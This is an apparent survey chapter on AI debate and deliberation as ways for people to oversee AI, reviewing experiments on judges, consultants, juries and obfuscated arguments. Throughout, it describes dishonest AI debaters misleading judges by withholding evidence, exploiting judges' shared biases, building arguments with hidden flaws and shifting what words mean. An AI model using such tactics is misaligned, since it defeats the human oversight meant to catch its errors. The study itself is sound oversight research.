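Writing a joint text is slow, and a human mediator can work with only a limited number of people. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI system, the Habermas Machine, that drafts statements for a group. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement in the same way.

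Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

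That election selects for agreement without checking whether a statement is true. Suppose four members of a group of five wrongly believe that a local bridge is unsafe, while the fifth has read the inspection report and knows the bridge is sound. A draft that calls for urgent repairs will beat one that says the bridge passed its inspection. More accurate predictions of members' preferences would make the false statement more certain to win. The fifth member can mention the report in a criticism, and the revised draft may include it, but the other four members' predicted preferences still determine which version the group sees.

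The fall in disagreement doesn't measure accuracy either. If the fifth member gave in, the group would be more wrong even though it was less divided. Tessler and colleagues set out to help people find common ground, and questions like the voting age have no known correct answer, so their experiments could not show whether opinions had moved towards the truth.

Some researchers have proposed supplementing real deliberations with ones that a language model simulates entirely, using invented participants. They acknowledge that it is not yet known whether such simulations would reach sound judgements. An assembly that used AI to draft its report could reduce the risk of agreeing on a mistake by separating the factual findings from the recommendations, as Oregon's panels do, and letting advocates on both sides challenge each finding before the members vote.

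## Do people judging AI debates find the right answer?

Oregon's panels spend days questioning two campaigns and then discuss what they heard, but in most experiments on AI debate, one person reads the arguments and decides alone. The first of these experiments used short arguments by human writers and found no benefit. Later ones found that judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after talking to a single adviser who was wrong half the time.

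The results of experiments from before 2025 are now of historical interest, because people wrote the arguments in some of them and the AI debaters in the others were far weaker than today's models. The designs still matter because later researchers have largely kept them.

### A story that only the debaters can read

Most of these experiments used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based mainly on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experimenters kept two answers to each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time. General knowledge is little help because the stories are fictional.

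One question was what an alien ship carrying human passengers is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and inferred that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The other side replied that there are no bounty hunters in the story, which no quotation can prove. A judge who can't read the story has to assume that the first writer would have quoted any passage that mentioned them.

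What an experiment shows about debate depends on the alternative it uses for comparison:

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What it means if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and two answers | The debate conveyed something useful |
| Quotations only | Passages that support each answer, without arguments | The arguments added something |
| Consultancy | One adviser, whom the experimenter tells which answer to defend | An opponent helps against an adviser who is wrong half the time |
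| Double consultancy | A separate case for each answer, with no replies | It helps if the two sides answer each other |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who defends the answer it thinks is right | Debate beats simply asking the AI |

### Short written arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Each writer read a story and defended one answer to a question about it in up to 500 characters, with one to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

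The judges were 194 workers from an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could see the whole story. Those who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the extracts raised this to between 72% and 74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68% and 72%.

Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or came with more extracts. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. Jurors who hear opposing experts show a similar general scepticism.

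The two arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, which may have been why they didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a counter-argument on each side in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose their judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the half who did best. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain if they were unsure.

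The result was much the same. Judges who had the story and the extracts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. Excluding abstentions, the final figures were 81% without arguments and 78% with them. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges earned more by answering only when they were at least 75% sure, and these figures rose to 83% in both groups. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

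Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and both averaged more than 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the counter-arguments responded clearly to the argument they were meant to answer.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited better debaters and did not let the judges read the story. Their 19 participants all worked at New York University and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, and six were members of the research team.

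In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that judges knew it was genuine. The judge, who could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. There was no time limit, but each extra round lowered the judge's score slightly. On average, debates lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

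Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence from the consultant, which an opposing debater would have had a strong reason to present.

In 46% of the debates that ended with the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Better debaters could fix the first problem, and requiring at least two rounds could fix the second.

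Consultancy seems worse when measured by the judges' scores than by its 74% accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who immediately answers "50%" scores −1, while one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, and the penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Judges with a consultant were therefore so confident in some of their wrong answers that they would have scored at least as well by always answering "50%".

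The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, which weakens the comparison. Judges learned the right answer after every session, so practice should have favoured consultancy, but the participants also changed over those months.

Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 debated badly, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges could also usually tell when it was defending the wrong answer as a consultant, which left little for an opponent to add. They were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer.

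### Persuasive language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the same model, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing. Software again marked which quotations were genuine. Debates lasted three rounds, and judges saw at most 900 words.

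The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with the others and explained their decisions well. Each then judged 47 questions, all about different stories, over four weeks. Over the whole project, including practice, judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each.

Judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% with no help. Debate beat consultancy whether judges could question the AI systems or only read a finished transcript. Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate, which is surprising because they could have asked about whatever confused them most.

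The judges were also more accurate when they were confident. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% sure of their answer in 65% of cases, and right in 94% of those. If overall accuracy was 88%, they must have been right in about 77% of the rest. An organisation could therefore accept the confident decisions and review the others more closely.

At least when the judges were AI models, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only where debaters can offer evidence the judge can verify. Without genuine quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

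### What changed between 2022 and 2024

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Right with both sides' arguments | Right in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument each | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with extracts only |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | 16 selected freelancers | 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with extracts only |
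| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 participants, who also debated | None | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 21 selected workers | None | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with no help |

The most important change is probably in what the experiments compared. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help people who already have the relevant extracts and can look at the story. The later ones tested whether two advocates are better than one unreliable advocate for people who have no other information. The answer could well be no to the first question and yes to the second, so the results may not conflict.

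But the comparison can't be the whole explanation, because judges in the later experiments who never saw the story were right more often than the 2022 judges who had it in front of them. Better debaters are one plausible reason. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy when the debaters were human but not when they were GPT-4, and Khan and colleagues found that debate helped after they made their AI debaters more persuasive.

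The later experiments also used different questions. Parrish and colleagues noticed that some of theirs asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers to these were defensible. The later experiments used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, which gives the honest side a clearer advantage.

Other explanations look weaker. Choosing good judges was not enough by itself, and neither was letting each side reply once, because the second 2022 experiment did both and arguments still didn't help. Extra time made almost no difference in a pilot for the first experiment, which tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. But having the story at hand might have mattered if judges spent their time searching it instead of weighing the arguments. The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each change contributed.

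### Judges who already hold a view

Judges of the story questions start with no opinion, but people asked about vaccines or masks usually have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate still works when judges already have an opinion. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work could easily get this wrong.

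The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Judges said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and had scientific sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, which took about 11 minutes each.

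| Judges' beliefs | Debate: right before | Debate: right after | Consultancy: right before | Consultancy: right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise its lead over consultancy, which was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 points among sceptical ones, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The lead was larger among mainstream judges only because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptical judges more accurate.

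Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too readily. When the consultant disagreed with their first answer, they changed 31 of 40 judgements if the consultant was right and 46 of 76 if the consultant was wrong. Sceptical judges changed 31 of 43 and 25 of 64. Both groups usually accepted a good correction, but sceptical judges were better at resisting a bad one, which in the terms used for expert witnesses means they showed more sensitivity. The groups are small, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

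Like Carro and colleagues, the researchers could count how often judges switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Much of debate's benefit therefore came from protecting correct beliefs.

After debates, judges' stated confidence was only slightly more accurate than if they had always said "50%". The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, and would have scored 0.25 by always saying "50%".

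Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the experiment doesn't show how people with strong views on climate respond to a debate. No group read the scientific sources without the arguments, so some of the 7-point gain could have come from the sources alone.

### Judges who defer to the AI

People's scrutiny of AI may contribute less to the success of oversight experiments than it appears to. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with an AI model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people could get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it.

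Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants kept their own answer if they thought they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the results. In the transcripts for factual questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest among people who had sent none.

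A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, which gives about 55 correct answers. A model that is right on 65% of any set of questions gets 65. If the person copies the model on the 60 questions they don't know, they get 40 + 39, or 79. But they also accept every mistake the model makes on those 60. As models take on questions that none of their supervisors can answer, the strategy becomes believing the model on everything.

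The reanalysis makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it. People also send more messages when a question is hard, so the same pattern could appear even if their messages were useful. Bowman and colleagues also used QuALITY questions, and on those Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants could not have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy would not have helped them.

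#### Testing debate against the model's own answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half also saw the model's best argument for each possible answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but they still did not beat the model they were supposed to be checking, which was right 75% of the time on its own.

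The second experiment gave people much more time but did not involve debate. In it, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into when checking its answer.

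People given GPT-4's lists were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so accepting all its answers would have worked at least as well as 16 hours of research. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant explained that they had found no information that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Experts thought only 39% of the points on GPT-4's lists for these questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

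These participants had no one with a reason to find the contrary evidence, which is the role of an opposing debater. The results are therefore a warning about unaided checking more than about debate. Recchia and colleagues say they did not test debates with several rounds. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-authored, examines debate itself.

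#### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Beating an adviser who is wrong half the time may be weak evidence that an oversight method works. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with open consultancy, in which the AI defends the answer it thinks is right. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any method had beaten open consultancy. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make the related criticism that experiments on debate do not generalise to other oversight methods.

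How much judges' errors matter depends on what the debate is for. Suppose an AI system answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and judges decide correctly 88% of the time after a debate about each answer, whether the system was right or wrong. The judges would reject 44 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 114 of the 950 right ones. Someone who only wants answers would be worse off using the debates, because the judges would make 880 correct decisions, while accepting all the system's answers would give 950.

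The debates are still useful for finding mistakes. They narrow 1,000 answers to 158 that deserve a closer look, and those contain nearly all the errors. A judge who always accepts the system's answer finds none of the errors and is also useless for training, since the system would earn the same reward whether it was right or wrong. Open consultancy is therefore the right comparison for someone seeking advice, while ordinary consultancy is closer to the situation of someone who fears the AI may be trying to mislead them. It would help if experimenters always reported accuracy separately for cases where the AI was wrong.

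### What do the arguments add?

A debate gives the judge quotations as well as arguments, so if judges do better with a debate than with no help, either could be the reason. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy even though the debates revealed only 61% as much of the story, so the amount quoted doesn't explain the difference. Which passages the judge saw probably mattered more. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that settles the question, but in a debate the opponent will quote it. Debaters and consultants can withhold quotations but not fake them, as with the documents in the flooded-stockroom case.

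It is less clear that arguing about the quotations helps. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from arguments once people had extracts from both sides. Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately and together, though only with AI judges. Judges did best when the debaters could only quote, worse when they could quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. The arguments seem to have let the dishonest side explain away the evidence. Two opposed debaters still chose what the judge saw when they could only quote, so this result counts against the arguments, not against adversarial presentation.

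Other experiments with AI judges suggest that debaters' replies to each other improve accuracy, but less than hearing both sides does. On the harder questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with a separate consultant for each answer and 65.7% with a debate. Hearing both sides accounts for about five of the nine percentage points gained, and replies for the rest. On easier questions, judges did as well with separate consultants as with a debate. More discouragingly, Elasky and Nakasako report that AI judges did as well or better when they saw only the debaters' answers and not the debate.

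People may get more out of arguments than AI judges do, since sound reasoning often corrected the Paris students' mistakes on logic problems. The argument in a logic problem is itself the evidence, and the reader can check each step, whereas the evidence for an answer about a story is a passage that somebody has to find, and an argument can only interpret it. Arguments should therefore help most on questions where a correct answer can be shown to be correct. Experimenters could test this by giving people who can't see the source both sides' quotations, with and without the arguments, and repeating the comparison with math or logic problems. None of the experiments discussed here did this with human judges.

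## Do several judges do better than one?

Most experiments on AI debate use a single judge for each decision. UK AISI asks in its research agenda whether it would help to pool several people's ratings, to give confident people more weight, or to let people discuss a question before they rate it. Carro and colleagues tested all three on AI debates, partly in response to a theoretical argument for using juries.

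### Why a panel might be harder to fool

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a jury whose members make different errors may reduce this risk.

Suppose each judge would get 10% of all possible questions wrong. To fool a single judge, a debater has to steer the debate onto one of those questions. To fool a majority of three, it needs a question that at least two of them would get wrong. If the judges' errors are independent, only 2.8% of questions would work (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and with seven judges only 0.3% would. If the judges all get the same questions wrong, the figure stays at 10% however many judges there are.

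People do seem to share some weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined debates in which one debater used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias. In 196 cases where judges explained their decisions, they sided with that debater 121 times, or 62%, and none of the kinds of reasoning they relied on protected them. By the jury theorem, a larger jury would make this worse. If each member independently had a 62% chance of siding with that debater, a majority of an 11-member jury would do so about 80% of the time.

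A jury also needs members of roughly equal ability, which *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists among the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two others 60% of the time, their majority is right only 74% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone. Giving confident judges more weight could solve this, but only if the better judges are also more confident.

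Even a varied jury makes some errors that a debater can exploit. If it misjudges 0.3% of a million possible questions, that leaves about 3,000, and a capable debater might find one. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests changing the rules of the debate instead. Suppose people misjudge at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may change the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that share. Alice can then win only with an argument that survives those errors, for example because it has several separate lines of support.

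It is hard to know how large the share is. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but about most of the strange ones that trained debaters lead them to. In reply to a reader's comment, Irving suggested that larger teams of experts could sometimes check the answers to estimate the share. A jury might make the share smaller, so it could be used alongside this rule.

### People judging alone, voting and talking

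Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507, after excluding people who failed an attention check and some others. They chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). For each subject, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements that followed from them. One false belief was that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who holds it is likely to think that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then gave up. The matching true statement was that the United States banned such flights.

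Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words. One defended the false statement about aircraft by arguing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges had no source to check whether supersonic airliners had ever flown, and the debaters had no verified quotations to offer. Each person judged only one debate.

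| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
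| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. After Carro and colleagues corrected for this, only the gains for single judges and for the two kinds of voting remained significant. The 11-point gain among people who went on to discuss the debate was no longer significant, and neither was the 24-point gain, from 20% to 44%, among single judges who had started with a false general belief. In every condition, people who started with a false belief still ended up wrong more often than right.

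Three of these groups had done the same thing by the end of the debate, but their gains were 16, 11 and 4 points. Across all three, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate than the 16 points among single judges, who happened to start with the lowest accuracy.

Debate still compares well with consultancy. After a debate, 19 single judges switched from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong. After a consultancy, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they became no more accurate.

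It is less clear that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. Carro and colleagues suggest that it does, because people were right 58.4% of the time on a question about a related point. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

#### Voting

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate, so the members never met as a group. In the weighted version, each vote counted according to the judge's confidence. If two judges chose one statement with a confidence of 40 each and the third chose the other with 90, the third judge's choice would win by 90 to 80.

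The 19-point gain for both kinds of vote overstates how useful voting was, because a majority vote magnifies any difference between individual accuracy and 50%, in either direction. If individuals improve by 11 points, from 48% to 59%, the majority of three independent judges improves by 16, from 47% to 63%, even though no judge has learned anything more. It is fairer to compare final accuracy, which was 62.5% for the majority and about 59% for individuals. That difference is close to what the jury theorem predicts, but small enough to be chance.

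The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is even weaker. The weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 groups, and the ordinary vote was right in 45. Weighting might still help, because people whose confidence after a debate was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same analysis.

Voting did little to help groups that shared a false belief. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83% of the time when most members had started with a true general belief, but only 42% of the time when most had started with a false one.

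#### Discussion

In the human discussions, two to four people typed messages to each other for 3 to 10 minutes, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Six people switched from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the other discussion condition, each person talked to two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told what they were. The researchers had each model argue for a different statement, so the conversation was closer to a second debate than to a jury's deliberation. Nine people switched from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

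Discussion probably failed to help partly because the judges had all read the same debate. No judge had a fact that the others lacked, as members of hidden-profile groups do, and none could prove who was right. The discussions were also short, whereas the mock juries that became better at telling two cancer experts apart had up to half an hour. With 127 people, the experiment could also have missed a gain of a few points, so it does not show that discussion is useless.

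### Panels of AI judges

AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help AI models even when they judged alone. The five commercial models tested were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, presumably because they already knew many of the answers. Of these, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

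To create judges who were often wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. They then formed panels of three or seven in which one side had a majority of one. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In mixed panels, the judges were drawn from the five commercial models, and each had an invented identity that included a religion and a political affiliation.

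| Panel | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform, had to agree | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Three, uniform | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Seven, uniform | 51% | 51% | 48% |
| Three, mixed | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Seven, mixed | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Three, uniform, majority vote | 51% | 54% | – |
| Seven, uniform, majority vote | 53% | 56% | – |
| Three, uniform, weighted vote | 53% | 55% | – |
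| Seven, uniform, weighted vote | 63% | 62% | – |

None of the voting panels improved significantly after a debate, and panels of seven did not end up significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5 points. Nearly all the loss came from panels where most judges had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Some of this drop may be due to the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never reached agreement. About 16 of the 386 panels never agreed, and 24 went from right to wrong during discussion, so up to two thirds of those 24 may have failed to agree rather than agreed on the wrong answer. Both outcomes are failures for a procedure that has to produce a decision, but only agreement on the wrong answer means that the judges persuaded each other of something false.

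#### Uniform and mixed panels

Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven by 6 points and lowered the accuracy of uniform panels of seven by 3. This difference was clearly significant, but the smaller difference between mixed and uniform panels of three was not. The mixed panels of seven had already lost 3 points during the debate, so they finished only 3 points above where they started.

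Minorities behaved differently in the two kinds of panel:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 26% | 18% |
| Seven, uniform | 17% | 9% |
| Three, mixed | 19% | 26% |
| Seven, mixed | 11% | 28% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they were slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive, which would count against the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But in the tests they report for uniform panels, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities was not statistically significant after correction, although the difference between uniform and mixed panels of seven was.

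The experiment cannot show that variety caused the improvement in mixed panels. As the researchers acknowledge, they changed the models and the invented identities at the same time, so either change could be responsible. The mixed panels also started about 10 points more accurate, and their judges were the least likely to adopt the false belief they had been given. Discussion may have helped because more of the judges already had the right answer. The researchers also told judges to keep to their assigned perspective but to change it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge who held on to a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

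Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* had panels of three, drawn from its five best AI judges, decide whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests a similar problem with panels of AI judges. Nine judges are worth two independent ones when the correlation between their errors is about 0.44, by the formula given earlier.

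Carro and colleagues found an error that copies of a model would share. After a debate, Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, but only 27% of the time when it came second. Adding more copies of Gemma as judges would not correct this, since they would all favor whichever argument came first. Running each debate in both orders would at least reveal the problem.

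### What remains untested

The experiment supports the warning about shared bias. In uniform panels of three where two judges had the false belief, the majority vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. With seven judges, it rose only from 17% to 21%.

The more hopeful part of the theory is that judges who make different mistakes can outvote each other's errors. Carro and colleagues had mixed panels discuss but not vote, so they did not test the combination that the theory most clearly favours. They did have human groups vote, but did not choose the members for having different weaknesses.

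The debaters also had little opportunity to exploit the judges. The researchers assigned the statements to be debated and did not tell the debaters what the judges believed, so the debaters could not look for a question that most of the panel would get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider protection against that kind of search crucial, but Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance. AI companies have since released much stronger models than Claude Opus 4.5, and these might be better at finding such questions. The statements were simple factual claims that the researchers wrote themselves, and no subject expert checked them.

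Three judges need three times as much human attention as one, and in this experiment they were right only about 4 to 7 percentage points more often. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited attention among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. An organisation with a fixed number of judges would have to decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth checking a third as many answers.

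## What happens when the debaters are far more capable than the judge?

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters' main advantage was that they had read something the judge had not. Debaters that also reason much better than the judge create two new problems. An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to show where, and a dishonest one may learn which mistakes the judge tends to make.

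### One bad step in a hundred

Suppose an AI system gives a hundred-step argument that a new drug is safe. The conclusion depends on every step, and one of them is wrong. The opposing system has good reason to think the drug is dangerous, perhaps because similar drugs have harmed people, but it can't tell which step is wrong. The judge has time to examine only one step. If the opponent picks that step at random, the judge finds the flaw 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees a correct step, as they would if the whole argument were sound, so debates over flawed and sound arguments look almost the same.

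An obfuscated argument reaches a wrong conclusion through a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people about physics puzzles. They could construct such arguments for every puzzle they had been studying. Their evidence is informal, because they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

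The opponent can still point out that small doubts about each step add up. If each of the hundred steps is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, all of them are right only 37% of the time. If each is 99.9% likely to be right, the figure is 90%. The judge would have to tell these two levels of certainty apart, which is probably too hard for anyone. A dishonest opponent can also raise the same doubt about a sound argument.

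A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false conclusion, it picks a statement that is as likely to be true as false. It then claims that the statement is true, and that if the statement is true, the conclusion follows. In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

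The prime-counting game avoided this problem because the opponent could count the primes in each half of the range and see which total was wrong. Barnes and Christiano contrast this kind of case with a question about RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim it has no factors below some point and none above it. The opponent knows one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

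Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the opponent could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. They worry more about questions where an expert's judgement rests on experience. A physicist may sense that an argument approaches a problem in a suspicious way but be unable to justify that suspicion to a layperson.

The danger depends on how many steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. If the drug argument fails only when at least 30 of its hundred steps are wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find a bad one about 98% of the time. If one bad step is enough, ten checks will find it only 10% of the time. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions depend on arguments too long and fragile to verify this way.

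### Questioning a copy of the opponent

In AI debate, cross-examination deals with a simpler trick, changing what a word means as the debate goes on. In *Writeup*, an earlier report on the same project, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Unrestricted debates fell short even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, partly because dishonest debaters avoided committing to anything.

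One puzzle concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displaced by the ice and air together need not rise. If it means both the ice and the air, that total determines whether the tub overflows, but it does not increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking.

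The procedure for preventing this has three steps:

1. The experimenters save a copy of a debater immediately after it makes a statement.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it does not know which part of the argument the opponent plans to attack.
3. The opponent can quote the answer to the judge.

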